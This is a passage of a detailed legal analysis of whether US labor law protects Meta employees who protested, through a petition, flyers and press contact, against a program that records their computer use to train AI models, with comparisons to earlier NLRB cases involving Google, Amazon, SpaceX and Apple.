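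The company also had a rule against leaving work without the foreman's permission. The Court held that an employer cannot use such a rule to punish protected action, because the employer could then prevent any walkout by withholding permission. The Court accepted that Section 7 does not protect some group action, such as violence or breach of contract, but it found nothing of that kind in the machinists' walkout. The Meta employees' petition was much milder than the walkout, since signing a petition does not stop work.

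### How far "mutual aid or protection" reaches

The machinists' demand for a warmer shop directly concerned their own working conditions. *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1978, involved issues less directly tied to the workplace. Eastex made paper products in Silsbee, Texas, where a union represented its roughly 800 production employees. In 1974 union officers asked to hand out a newsletter in parts of the plant where nobody was working. Two of its four sections promoted the union, and the company did not object to those. The third urged employees to write to legislators to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, to the Texas constitution. The fourth criticized the president for vetoing an increase in the federal minimum wage and urged readers to register to vote.

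Eastex refused permission, arguing that Section 7 covers only disputes between employees and their own employer over something the employer can change. The Court disagreed, seven to two. It said that Congress had protected action for "mutual aid or protection" as well as for bargaining, and that employees may try to "improve their lot as employees" through legislatures, courts and other outside channels. Eastex already paid more than the minimum wage, but the Board had reasoned that the minimum influences wages well above it. It also did not matter that these were political issues. The D.C. Circuit (1981) later read *Eastex* as holding that a political label does not by itself remove protection.

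The Court also held that employees may act in support of people who work for someone else. That helps the Meta signers, who asked for a commitment covering contingent workers as well as themselves. A Meta software engineer does not lose protection by asking the company to stop recording a staffing agency's employee.

The link between the activity and employees' interests must not be too "attenuated", as Berger explains in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness but Leaves Mutual Aid or Protection*. The Court left the Board to decide case by case when a link is too weak. In *Alstate*, the Board held that the remark about tips fell outside Section 7 partly for this reason. It considered tipping a matter between customer and worker, from which the employer was "essentially detached". The dissenting member, Lauren McFerran, replied that tips are part of what such workers earn. *Miller Plastic*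 left this part of *Alstate* in place, so an employer can still cite it.

It would not help Meta much, because Meta was closely involved in the monitoring. The company chose the software, installed it on computers that employees must use, and at first refused to let them turn it off.

### Is the recording a working condition?

The main argument for protecting the petition is that MCI changes what working at Meta is like. It runs on employees' work equipment while they work. An engineer who knows that a program may take a screenshot at any moment will probably write messages differently, and she may stop using the computer for anything personal. Like the cold in the machine shop, constant recording is something employees have to put up with to do their jobs.

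In *Anheuser-Busch* (2004), the Board ruled that a unionized employer had to bargain before installing surveillance cameras, thereby treating the cameras as a term or condition of employment. *Eastex* established that Section 7 covers more than the duty to bargain does, so it should easily cover a protest over monitoring.

Meta could reply that MCI is different from a camera used to catch misconduct. It has promised to use the data only to train models, not to judge performance, so by its account nobody's pay, hours or prospects depend on the recordings. But the temperature in the Baltimore shop did not affect anyone's pay either. Employees may also protest because they doubt a promise, especially when they cannot check whether the company is keeping it.

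A better argument for Meta is that the petitioners are challenging a product decision. Meta's stated reason for MCI, The Jerusalem Post reported, is that its models "need real examples" of computer use, and choosing training data is a core task for a company that builds AI models. Collective bargaining law leaves some decisions about the direction of a business to management alone.

That argument is mistaken because employees may protest decisions that Meta is entitled to make. Whether to keep a plant open is a basic business decision, yet the Third Circuit held that Vincer acted for mutual aid or protection when he challenged it, because the decision affected the working conditions of everyone in the building. Eastex proposed limiting Section 7 to matters within the employer's control, but even that narrow rule would not have helped Meta, which has full control over MCI.

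The argument is stronger when a product decision does not affect employees' own work. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board denied protection to nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because it found that they were concerned for the patients, not themselves. The nurses worked in the same heat, so the case fits poorly with *Washington Aluminum*, but it shows how much can depend on whose interests a complaint is about. If Meta employees petitioned against training models on Instagram users' photographs, Meta could make the same objection, and it might succeed.

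### Strong and weak grounds

*Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* contains both kinds of complaint. Its strongest passages concern the signers' own position at work. The signers object to the recording of their keystrokes and screens, the likely capture of their Social Security numbers and health information, and the lack of consent. They also complain that executives could opt out when others could not, which is a classic workplace grievance about unequal treatment.

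The signers had warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure", and the data exposure in June supported their warning. Bosworth then told staff that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Under *Washington Aluminum*, the protest did not have to be reasonable to be protected, but these events make it harder to dismiss the privacy concern as remote from the signers' working lives.

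The fear of training one's own replacement would also be a strong ground for protection, because few things matter more to employees than keeping their jobs. Platformer linked MCI to systems that "might one day replace" the workers it records, and Meta confirmed mass layoffs within days of announcing it. But the petition doesn't mention layoffs or replacement. It comes closest when it quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that people "will be more important in the future, not less". A signer who relied on this ground would need other evidence that the fear was part of the protest. Such evidence appears to exist in the angry discussions on Meta's internal platforms, but the petition would be easier to defend if it had included a sentence about jobs.

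Other passages in the petition have a weaker link to employees' jobs. The signers warn that the program creates regulatory risks for Meta, which is a concern about the company's interests. They also mention a fine over users' passwords and a leak of users' data. These examples support the privacy complaint if they are meant to show how Meta might treat employees' data, but they have little to do with anyone's job if they are meant as criticism of how Meta treats its users. The appeal to "Building AI Responsibly", a phrase from Meta's code, is an ethical argument about what kind of company Meta should be. An employee who opposed MCI only because she thinks AI agents are bad for society would be close to the point where the link to her job is too weak for legal protection.

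The letter's weak passages raise the question of whether the signers could lose their protection. In *Eastex*, the Supreme Court declined to decide a related question, whether a whole newsletter is protected when some of its sections are not. The judge who first heard that case thought it would be, even if two sections were unprotected. The appeals court disagreed, saying that including some protected material could not protect material that was significantly unprotected. The Meta letter is in a safer position than a newsletter with four separate topics because all its arguments support one demand, that Meta not collect employees' computer-use data to train AI, and that demand is about how Meta treats its employees.

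### What a prosecutor's withdrawn memo still shows

Former General Counsel Abruzzo reached the same conclusion in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022), writing that it was "clear under extant law" that employers may not discipline employees for protesting together against workplace surveillance. Her successor's office withdrew the memo in 2025, and Law and the Workplace's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026) reports that Carey has endorsed the withdrawal of some guidance from that period.

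Abruzzo's statement about protest still holds after the memo's withdrawal because it rests on Supreme Court and Board decisions, which a General Counsel cannot repeal. In the memo, she distinguished between existing law, which she said she would enforce, and a new framework for limiting monitoring, which she would ask the Board to adopt. She presented the statement about protest as existing law, citing *Washington Aluminum* and *Accel, Inc.* (2003). In *Accel*, the Board ruled that an employer had unlawfully fired employees for protesting against an order to work through a scheduled break.

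Neither decision involved surveillance, so "clear" was a little strong. Abruzzo was extending decisions about cold workplaces and missed breaks to cameras and keystroke loggers, and a judge in a Meta case would have to do the same. That is a small extension, because the Board already treats workplace cameras as a condition of employment when a union wants to bargain over them.

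## Where and how employees may protest, and what loses protection

The Act does not protect every method of pursuing a protected aim. An engineer who secretly deletes MCI from her team's laptops wants the same thing as the people who signed the petition, but Meta could lawfully fire only the engineer. The petition's aim very probably qualifies for protection, so Meta's best lawful ground for disciplining a protester would be when, where or how that person protested.

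### Flyers and signatures in the office

In *Republic Aviation Corp. v. NLRB* (1945), an aircraft manufacturer had banned all soliciting in its plant and fired a worker who handed out union application cards at lunch. The Supreme Court upheld the Board's presumption that an employer may forbid soliciting during working time but not during employees' own time, even on company property. The presumption balances employers' control of their buildings against employees' need for somewhere to talk to each other. An employer can overcome it by showing special circumstances, such as a need to maintain production or discipline.

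In *Stoddard-Quirk Manufacturing Co.* (1962), the Board adopted a stricter rule for distributing literature than for soliciting support. An employer may ban leafleting in work areas at all times, because leaflets create litter and employees can take one at the door to read later. Soliciting support requires a conversation, so the Board lets employees do it anywhere on their own time. The Board treats offering a union card as solicitation because the person offering it wants an immediate signature. The same reasoning covers asking a colleague to sign a petition.

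| | Working time | Own time, in a work area | Own time, elsewhere on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a signature | Employer may forbid | Employer must normally allow | Employer must normally allow |
| Handing out flyers | Employer may forbid | Employer may forbid | Employer must normally allow |

The Board applies these presumptions whether or not the employees have a union. The Meta flyers count as literature, so their location matters. RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices* reports that they appeared in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers.

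Leafleting is most clearly protected in the restrooms, because Meta employees don't work there. It is nearly as clearly protected at a vending machine in a kitchen or break room. A vending machine in a corridor beside the desks is harder to classify, but the Board generally protects leafleting in areas that employees use for both work and other purposes. The D.C. Circuit upheld that approach in *DHL Express, Inc. v. NLRB* (2016), which concerned union literature in a hallway.

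Employees have the weakest case for distributing flyers in meeting rooms. Engineers go there to work, so Meta could probably ban flyers there even at lunchtime. Employees would have a better argument about a room they regularly use for lunches or social clubs. If the ban were valid, Meta could discipline someone for leaving flyers in a meeting room, but not the people who then signed the petition.

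It also matters whether the employees left the flyers loose or stuck them up. RTÉ reports only that they "appeared" in these places, while the Greek newspaper To Vima describes them as posted. Employees have no general right under the Act to use an employer's walls or notice boards, so Meta could forbid all posters, even in a break room, but it could not take down the petition flyers while leaving up advertisements for apartments and charity runs.

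Working time is difficult to define for salaried engineers, who rarely have fixed breaks. The Board uses the term for the time when an employee should be working, not the whole day between arrival and departure. An engineer who puts out flyers on the way to lunch is on her own time. If she leaves a design review to do it, she is probably using working time, although Meta would struggle to justify punishing her if it lets people leave meetings for personal errands such as collecting parcels.

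*Republic Aviation* also protected employees who wore union buttons at work, but the law on union insignia is now unsettled. In *Tesla* (2022), the Board held that any restriction on such insignia is presumptively unlawful. Benesch's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* (2026) reports that the Second Circuit rejected that standard on 2 September 2026, as the Fifth Circuit had already done. The Second Circuit told the Board to consider how far a policy intrudes on employees' rights, whether the employer applies it neutrally and consistently, and the circumstances. A total ban on protest stickers at Meta would be hard to defend under either approach, especially in an office with no dress code. A limit on their size would be easier to defend under the Second Circuit's approach than under the Board's.

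### Company email and internal platforms

Employees have much weaker rights on Meta's computer systems than in its break rooms. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board extended the reasoning of *Republic Aviation* to email, presuming that employees who already used a company's email system for work could also use it for protected communication on their own time. The Board overruled that decision in *Caesars Entertainment* (2019). It held that an employer may restrict its email and other IT systems to business use, because the employer owns them and employees can usually reach each other in other ways.

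*Caesars* is still the law. The Democratic majority that controlled the Board from 2021 never overruled it, and the current Republican majority has little reason to. The *Caesars* rule has two exceptions.

The first covers the rare workplace where company systems are the only reasonable means for employees to communicate. The Board did not define this further. Meta's office staff would probably not qualify, since they can talk at lunch and most have personal phones. A fully remote engineer who has never met her colleagues and knows only their work addresses has a better argument, but Meta would reply that she can find many colleagues on social media.

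The second exception, for discrimination, is likely to matter more at Meta. An employer may not forbid protected messages while allowing similar messages about other subjects. The Board explained what counts as similar in *Register Guard* (2007), a case about a newspaper employee who sent union emails. It held that an employer may draw neutral lines, such as allowing personal messages but banning appeals for outside organizations, as long as it does not single out protected activity. In 2009, however, the D.C. Circuit found that the newspaper had discriminated, because it had allowed much other non-work email and its written policy did not contain the distinction it relied on in court.

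Meta's employees argued about MCI for weeks on the company's internal platforms, and executives joined in. This makes it harder for Meta to claim that it reserves those platforms for business. It could still adopt a neutral rule, such as a ban on links to all outside petitions. But if it has let employees share petitions about the cafeteria or a local park, deleting only the MCI petition would look like discrimination.

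The same test would apply to the employee's analysis of MCI's logs, which disappeared from an internal platform. The removal may have been lawful if Meta acted under a rule against publishing security details and has enforced that rule against other posts, but probably not if managers removed the analysis because colleagues were rallying around it. Nobody outside the company can tell why it was removed, or whether the author deleted it herself.

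The organizers avoided most of this risk by putting the petition on its own website. An employee who opens that site on her own phone during a break does not need permission to use Meta's systems.

### The slogan and the press

In the leading case on disloyalty, *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229, IBEW* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the company, the Supreme Court upheld a television station's firing of ten technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a contract dispute in 1949, technicians had handed out thousands of leaflets accusing the station of treating Charlotte as a second-class city by broadcasting stale programs. The leaflets did not mention the labor dispute, and the Court saw them as a disloyal attack on the employer's product with no visible connection to the employees' grievance.

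The Board now asks two questions about an appeal to outsiders. The employees must make clear that it relates to a dispute with their employer, and it must not be "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection. Courts disagree about how harshly employees may criticize a product if they meet the first condition:

- In *Sierra Publishing Co. v. NLRB* (1989), the Ninth Circuit protected newspaper employees who had written to advertisers about the paper's decline during contract talks.
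- In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), the Eighth Circuit refused to protect sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave. Their posters suggested that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees.

The first decision is more useful to Meta's California staff, who work in the Ninth Circuit, and its facts are especially relevant to a company that depends on advertising. But Meta could seek review of a Board order in another circuit where it does business, so employees cannot count on the Ninth Circuit hearing the case.

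The slogan "Employee Data Extraction Factory" is much milder than any of these appeals. It appeared on flyers that were addressed to colleagues and directed them to a petition about a specific workplace grievance. The slogan criticizes how Meta treats its staff, not the quality of Instagram or Meta's AI models. Newspapers later repeated it, but it would pass the Board's test even if the employees had given it to reporters themselves.

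Exaggeration does not forfeit protection. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that calling a strikebreaker a "traitor" was rhetorical hyperbole that nobody would read as an accusation of treason. Meta could object that the slogan is unfair, since the company says it has safeguards and uses the data only for training. But few people would take "factory" literally either, and Meta does extract data from its employees' work.

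Factual claims lose protection only if the speaker knows they are false or recklessly disregards whether they are true. The petitioners' allegation that executives could opt out of MCI would therefore remain protected even if it turned out to be wrong, provided they had some basis for it. The claims of the employee who analyzed the logs are likewise protected. Meta disputes her conclusions, but she was not reckless, because she examined real files and colleagues repeated her work. She would lose protection if she had invented log entries.

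The Act also protects employees who take a workplace dispute to the press. In *DirecTV, Inc. v. NLRB* (2016), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Board's ruling in favor of satellite-television installers fired for complaining on a local news program. They objected to a pay policy that penalized them when customers' receivers were not connected to phone lines, and they described how they misled customers to avoid the penalty. The court accepted that the broadcast embarrassed the companies but found the workers had tied their criticism to their pay.

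A Meta engineer who tells Reuters that MCI records her keystrokes and that she objects has a stronger claim to protection than those installers did. She should speak for herself and mention the dispute. An employer may decide who speaks on its behalf, but it may not stop employees from speaking to journalists for themselves about their working conditions. Even the employer-friendly Board of 2019 agreed with this in *LA Specialty Produce*. If she instead told advertisers that Meta's AI agents were unreliable, without mentioning the monitoring, she would risk losing protection, as the Charlotte technicians did.

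### Confidential information

Employees may tell a reporter what they know about their own working conditions, but this right does not extend to every company document they can open. The Board usually protects employees who share what they learn in the ordinary course of their work, such as their own pay or how a new monitoring tool affects them. It gives much less protection to those who search private files or pass on records that the employer has good reason to keep secret. In *International Business Machines Corp.* (1982), it allowed IBM to fire an employee who had circulated confidential pay data compiled by the company, although pay is a central subject of protected discussion.

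At Meta, describing MCI to a journalist would very likely be protected, but leaking source code, user records or plans for an unreleased model would not. Protection is less certain for sharing the staff question-and-answer document about MCI. The document explains a working condition to the employees subject to it, and they could have described its contents from memory. But a complete copy may also contain technical details, which Meta would argue it may keep confidential regardless of the document's other contents.

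The exposure of MCI recordings inside Meta in June created another risk for protesting employees. Telling colleagues about the fault would have been a natural part of the protest, but downloading a coworker's private messages to prove it existed would have invaded the privacy the petition was meant to defend. That Meta had left the database open would be a poor excuse.

### Workplace rules that discourage protest

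An employer can violate Section 8(a)(1) just by having a rule that discourages protected activity. If Meta told employees not to discuss "internal tools" with anyone outside the company, an engineer might reasonably conclude that she could not complain to a union or a reporter about MCI, even though the rule does not mention protest.

The Board set the current test for such rules in *Stericycle* (2023). As Benesch explains, the General Counsel must first prove that the rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from using their rights. The Board interprets the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the employer for a living. If the General Counsel succeeds, the rule is presumptively unlawful. The employer can rebut that presumption by proving that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not protect that interest.

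The hypothetical ban would probably fail. Meta has a substantial interest in protecting its technology, but it could do so by listing what must stay secret, such as source code and unreleased products, and stating that employees may discuss their working conditions.

*Stericycle* replaced *Boeing* (2017), under which the Board weighed a rule's effect on employees' rights against the employer's reasons, without presuming the rule unlawful. Under *Boeing*, the Board also sorted rules into three categories, so employers could know in advance that some common types were acceptable. A broad confidentiality rule is more likely to be upheld under *Boeing*, because the employer does not have to show that it chose the narrowest workable wording.

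General Counsel Crystal Carey wants the Board to overrule *Stericycle*, and her August memo says she has already argued for this in *Honeywell International*. Her challenge to *Miller Plastic* has not yet reached a case. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) predicts a less stringent test than *Stericycle*, but probably not a simple return to *Boeing*, which critics found too complex. *Stericycle* was still binding at the end of September 2026, but it is among the protections in this area most likely to be overruled.

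Even without it, an employer could not adopt a rule in response to protected activity or use an otherwise valid rule to suppress that activity. If Meta had banned flyers from its break rooms on 13 May, the day after the protest, the timing alone would have been strong evidence of a violation.

### Disabling the tracker

A group of employees may generally stop all work to protest, as the machinists did in *Washington Aluminum*, but they may not stay at work, collect their pay and refuse the parts of the job they dislike. The Board reasons that strikers give up their wages, whereas employees who refuse one task are setting their own terms at the employer's expense. In *Audubon Health Care Center* (1983), the Board denied protection to nursing-home staff who kept caring for their usual patients but refused to cover a short-staffed section.

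A refusal can be unprotected even when it concerns a common workplace grievance. Bloomberg Government's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026) reports that in May the Board upheld a judge's finding that LaDonna Dawson's resistance to mandatory overtime was unprotected. Dawson acted alone, so the case is a weaker guide to what a group may do, but it suggests that a refusal may not get the same protection as a complaint.

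An engineer who uninstalled MCI and kept working would probably lose protection under this rule. She could argue that being recorded is not a task, so she was still doing all of her work. That distinction is reasonable, and the older cases on overtime and extra duties do not directly address it. But Meta made the recording a condition of using its laptops, and she would be accepting the job while rejecting that condition. Meta could also rely on an ordinary rule against tampering with company software. According to one employee, MCI was attached to the company's data-security tools, so removing it might have disabled some of those tools too.

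Running a script that moved the mouse at random to spoil the training data would be worse, because that would be sabotage, which Section 7 does not protect however many employees take part. The engineer's position would improve only if the recording itself violated the Act, because an employer has less right to insist that employees follow an unlawful order.

The half-hour pauses and exemptions that Meta introduced in June gave employees a safer option, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request. An employee who presses a pause button that Meta provides is not refusing anything. If a hundred colleagues agreed to press it at the same moment in protest, they would be acting together within the company's rules. Meta could respond by withdrawing the button for everyone on neutral grounds, but not by punishing those who used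 it.

These distinctions will matter again if Meta ends its suspension of MCI and makes the recording compulsory. An employee who then wanted to refuse it outright would have to join others in stopping work. An employer may not fire lawful strikers, but it can usually hire permanent replacements for them if the strike is over working conditions and not over a violation of the Act.

### Outbursts after *Lion Elastomers*

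Employees angry about surveillance and layoffs sometimes swear at executives. Until September 2026, the Board used three tests to decide whether such conduct lost protection: one for conduct toward managers at work, one for social media and most conversations among coworkers, and one for picket lines. The test for conduct toward managers came from *Atlantic Steel* (1979). Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Liberalized Section 7 Protection for Workplace Misconduct Incidents* (2023) lists its four factors: where the discussion took place, what it was about, the nature of the outburst, and whether the employer had provoked it with an unfair labor practice. Results under this test were hard to predict, but an employee could keep her protection despite language that would normally get someone fired.

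The Board ended these tests on 23 September 2026 in *Lion Elastomers LLC*, which Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) calls *Lion Elastomers III*. Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) reports that the decision restored *General Motors* (2020) as the controlling precedent. Under *General Motors*, the Board applies *Wright Line*, its usual test of an employer's motive, to abusive conduct during a protest. If the General Counsel shows that protected activity motivated the discipline, the employer can still win by proving that it would have punished the misconduct anyway.

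The Lion Elastomers case concerns a manufacturer in Port Neches, Texas. NLRB's *Lion Elastomers LLC*, the agency's public docket, shows that it began with a charge in December 2016. In 2020 the Board used *Atlantic Steel* to find that the company had unlawfully fired an employee. Later that year the Board abandoned *Atlantic Steel* in *General Motors*, and the Fifth Circuit then sent the Lion case back so that the Board could decide how the change affected it. By 2023 the Board had a Democratic majority, which used the returned case to overrule *General Motors* and restore the three tests.

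The Fifth Circuit vacated that decision in July 2024. It ruled that the Board had gone beyond the question the court sent back and violated the company's right to due process. In 2026 the Board concluded that the 2023 decision no longer had legal force, so *General Motors* still controlled. The Board therefore discarded the lenient tests mostly on procedural grounds, without needing to decide whether they were a good reading of the Act.

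Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* points out that this leaves some doubt about what the current members think of the tests themselves, and adds that the reasoning may make other precedents more vulnerable. *Miller Plastic* could be one, because the Third Circuit vacated part of that decision, but the comparison is weak because the court upheld the part on concerted activity. As of early December, there were no reports that the Board or a court had reversed the new *Lion Elastomers* decision.

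The change affects how employees may speak when they protest, but not their right to protest. WisBusiness' *NLRB decision gives employers more leeway on disciplining worker misconduct* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Michael Best, which advises employers to apply their conduct rules consistently and document their reasons. The petition and the flyers contain nothing abusive, so the decision barely affects them.

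The change could affect an engineer who called Andrew Bosworth an obscene name in a thread about opting out. Under the old tests, she could have pointed to the subject of the argument and the heat of the moment. Now her case would depend mainly on how Meta treats employees who insult executives over other matters. If it usually tells them to calm down, firing her would suggest that it was punishing her for protesting. If it has fired people for the same language in an argument about office parking, she would probably lose.

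## What happened in earlier cases brought by tech employees without a union

The leading decisions on group protest come from workplaces such as machine shops and hospitals. Office employees at Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Apple have since filed charges over protests that resemble the one at Meta, but the Board is not known to have decided whether any of those employers broke the law by firing them. Google and Amazon settled, and the agency dropped its case against SpaceX. In 2024, Meta lost a case before an administrative law judge over the severance agreements it offered to people it laid off. Its appeal to the Board appears to be still pending.

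### Google's browser notice

In September 2019, Google settled an NLRB case over complaints that it had stifled dissent. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that the company agreed to post a notice reminding employees of their rights under the Act. Two months later, Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, including software engineer Laurence Berland. Employees had criticized Google's contracts with US Customs and Border Protection and its hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions.

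In December, Google also fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. She had written a notice that popped up in colleagues' browsers when they visited IRI's website or Google's internal conduct guidelines. The notice read, "Googlers have the right to participate in protected concerted activities." Google objected to how she had added the code, not to the text. Spiers replied that writing browser notices was part of her job.

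A year later the agency issued a complaint, the formal accusation that follows when the General Counsel's staff find merit in a charge. The agency accused Google of spying on several employees and then firing Berland and Spiers, who the company said had violated data security policies (Fortune, 2020). The complaint did not cover the other three dismissals. By September 2021, the government was accusing Google of unlawfully firing all five (Fortune, 2021). President Biden had replaced the General Counsel by then, which probably explains the change.

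Berland reached a private settlement, which the NLRB approved in July 2021. The other four settled in March 2022, about 28 months after the first dismissals. Masmoudi (2022) reports that the terms were secret and that the judge had ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents it had tried to withhold as privileged. Spiers was glad about the result but said there is "no real recourse" for employees in her position.

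The settlements left open whether the Act protects employees who protest their company's choice of customers. Prosecutors had argued that it protected Google employees who objected to the company's work for the border agency, an issue further from employees' own working conditions than the recording of their keystrokes. A Board ruling for the Google employees would have helped any Meta employee whose objection to MCI is mainly ethical, but a settlement doesn't set a precedent that such an employee could cite.

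### Amazon's dismissal of two designers

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, user-experience designers in Seattle, helped lead Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. More than 8,700 employees signed the group's 2019 letter asking for a company climate plan. In the spring of 2020, the two women responded to the risk of COVID-19 in Amazon's warehouses by offering to match donations to workers there and inviting office colleagues to an online discussion with those workers. Amazon fired both women in April, saying they had repeatedly violated internal policies.

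The NLRB's Seattle office found merit in their charge a year later. Amazon settled on 29 September 2021, as the hearing was about to begin, and agreed to pay their lost wages and to post a notice telling employees that it could not fire them for exercising their rights. It did not admit breaking the law, and neither woman went back to work there.

This was the best of the known outcomes for the dismissed tech employees, and it took 17 months. The case is also a useful comparison for the Meta signers who spoke up for contingent workers, because Cunningham and Costa were office staff protesting about other people's conditions, and the regional office considered their case worth prosecuting. Its view is consistent with *Eastex*, but a regional finding of merit is only a decision to prosecute.

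### SpaceX and the airline law

In June 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter to executives in which they called Elon Musk's public behavior "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". They asked the company to distance itself from his statements and to enforce its conduct rules evenly. Within days, SpaceX fired several people involved in the letter, and it fired others later. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the campaign had made colleagues feel pressured to sign.

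Eight SpaceX engineers filed charges with the NLRB on 16 November 2022, and the agency issued its complaint on 3 January 2024. According to Proskauer, the complaint treated the letter as protected group action and the dismissals as retaliation. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and the Fifth Circuit paused the hearing.

SpaceX also argued that the Act did not cover it. It said that it was a carrier by air and therefore fell under the Railway Labor Act, which governs labor relations at railroads and airlines. In March 2024, the NLRB refused to dismiss the case on that ground because it wanted to establish the facts at a hearing first. In April 2025, under a new administration, the Acting General Counsel joined SpaceX in asking the court to let the NLRB consult the National Mediation Board, which administers the Railway Labor Act.

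The engineers argued that SpaceX had no airline certificate and picked its own customers. The National Mediation Board rejected both points on 14 January in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). It reasoned that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners, and that it had long treated helicopter companies as air carriers. It also found that SpaceX offered its services to the public, because the company advertised them on its website and had sold launches directly to more than 225 commercial customers. It did not matter that few people can afford a launch, because a carrier may serve a narrow market.

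The NLRB then dismissed the engineers' charges for lack of jurisdiction. By then, 44 months had passed since the first firings, and no judge had heard evidence about whether the Act protected the letter. The board also signaled that it would avoid future cases against SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's appeal in the constitutional suit, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026).

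Meta could not avoid a case on the same grounds, because it does not run anything like an airline. But it could try to delay one with a constitutional challenge. The Meta petition is also more closely connected to working conditions than the SpaceX letter, which was partly about the chief executive's online posts.

### Apple's confidentiality rules and the flyers in the break room

One of the Apple disputes involved the company collecting data from its staff to improve a product. Ashley Gjøvik, a senior engineering program manager, had complained about workplace safety and spoken publicly about an internal app that photographed employees' faces to help develop Apple's facial recognition. Apple fired her in September 2021, saying she had disclosed confidential product information. The next month it fired Janneke Parrish, an organizer of #AppleToo, a campaign in which employees shared accounts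 of harassment and unequal treatment. Apple said it fired Parrish for deleting material from work devices during an investigation into leaks.

The agency issued two complaints against Apple in the fall of 2024. The first alleged that Apple's confidentiality agreements and other policies discouraged protected activity. The second alleged that Apple had unlawfully restricted what employees could discuss on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and had fired an employee for advocating changes there. In 2025, Apple settled the dispute over its policies, and the agency dropped several other allegations, including one about a 2021 email in which chief executive Tim Cook told all staff that people who leak confidential information "do not belong here". Neither dismissal appears to have led to a Board ruling.

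In a smaller Apple case, managers at the company's World Trade Center store in New York questioned an employee about the union during a union drive and removed union flyers from a break room. The Board ruled against Apple in May 2024. The Fifth Circuit overturned the decision in July 2025, in part because it saw no evidence that Apple had treated union flyers differently from other papers left lying around. By the same reasoning, Meta could more easily defend removing a stack of flyers from a vending machine if it clears away all unattended paper. The case also shows that a New York dispute can go to the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans, which has often ruled against the Board.

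### Meta's severance agreements

Meta laid off 7,511 US employees between August 2022 and February 2023. According to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, 7,236 of them, about 96%, signed an agreement that gave them extra severance pay and other benefits.

In return they gave up legal claims against Meta and accepted two restrictions on what they could say, which LCW's *Sections Of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause* (2024) summarizes. The non-disparagement clause barred "disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about Meta's products, its operations or the circumstances of the person's departure. The confidentiality clause barred former employees from revealing the agreement's terms, except to close family, financial advisers, an arbitrator or a court.

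One of the signers filed a charge on 22 February 2023, the day after the Board decided *McLaren Macomb*, a case about similar clauses at a Michigan hospital. Administrative Law Judge Andrew Gollin ruled against Meta on 19 July 2024. Meta had pointed to a third clause saying that former employees were free to contact the NLRB and help with its investigations. Gollin found this was not enough, because the Act also protects people who talk to colleagues and the public about their working conditions. The exception was also four or five pages away from the restrictions, which had no time limit.

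The judge ordered Meta to stop using the two clauses and to post a notice that it would no longer enforce them. But Meta appealed to the Board in September 2024, and a judge's order does not bind an employer while such an appeal is pending. As of January 2026, the NLRB's docket, *Meta Platforms, Inc*, listed no filings after October 2024. There was no report of a Board ruling by early December.

### The precedent behind the ruling

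In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital offered severance agreements to eleven employees it was permanently laying off. The Board held that an employer violates Section 8(a)(1) merely by offering an agreement that requires people to give up Section 7 rights, even if nobody signs it and the employer never enforces it. The exception is a narrowly tailored restriction. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) notes that a clause restricting only statements made with reckless disregard for the truth may be lawful.

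That decision overruled two from 2020, *Baylor University Medical Center* and *IGT*. They had allowed such clauses if the agreement was voluntary, affected only what people did after leaving, and was not offered in coercive circumstances, such as after an unlawful dismissal. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit upheld the Board's order without deciding which approach is right. The hospital had also bypassed its employees' union, and the court found the agreements unlawful in light of that. Meta had no union to bypass, so the court's reasoning gives little support to the ruling against the company.

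The NLRB has been moving away from *McLaren Macomb* since 2025. That February, Acting General Counsel William Cowen withdrew a memo that told regional offices how to enforce it, citing a backlog of cases (Perkins Coie, 2026). The withdrawal did not change the law, and *Prime Communications, LP and Spencer D. Smith* (NLRB, 2026), decided on 7 April, applied *McLaren Macomb* to a phone retailer that had paid a departing employee $5,000 for a promise not to criticize it, even truthfully. Two of the three Board members said they would be open to reconsidering the precedent but lacked the customary third vote.

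The current majority has that vote, and Brightmine (2026) lists *McLaren Macomb* among the decisions it could reverse. Carey has asked the Board to overturn that decision in *Valley Radiology*, a case about a doctor who resigned while she still owed part of a $50,000 signing bonus. Her employer offered to let her keep the money in exchange for her silence.

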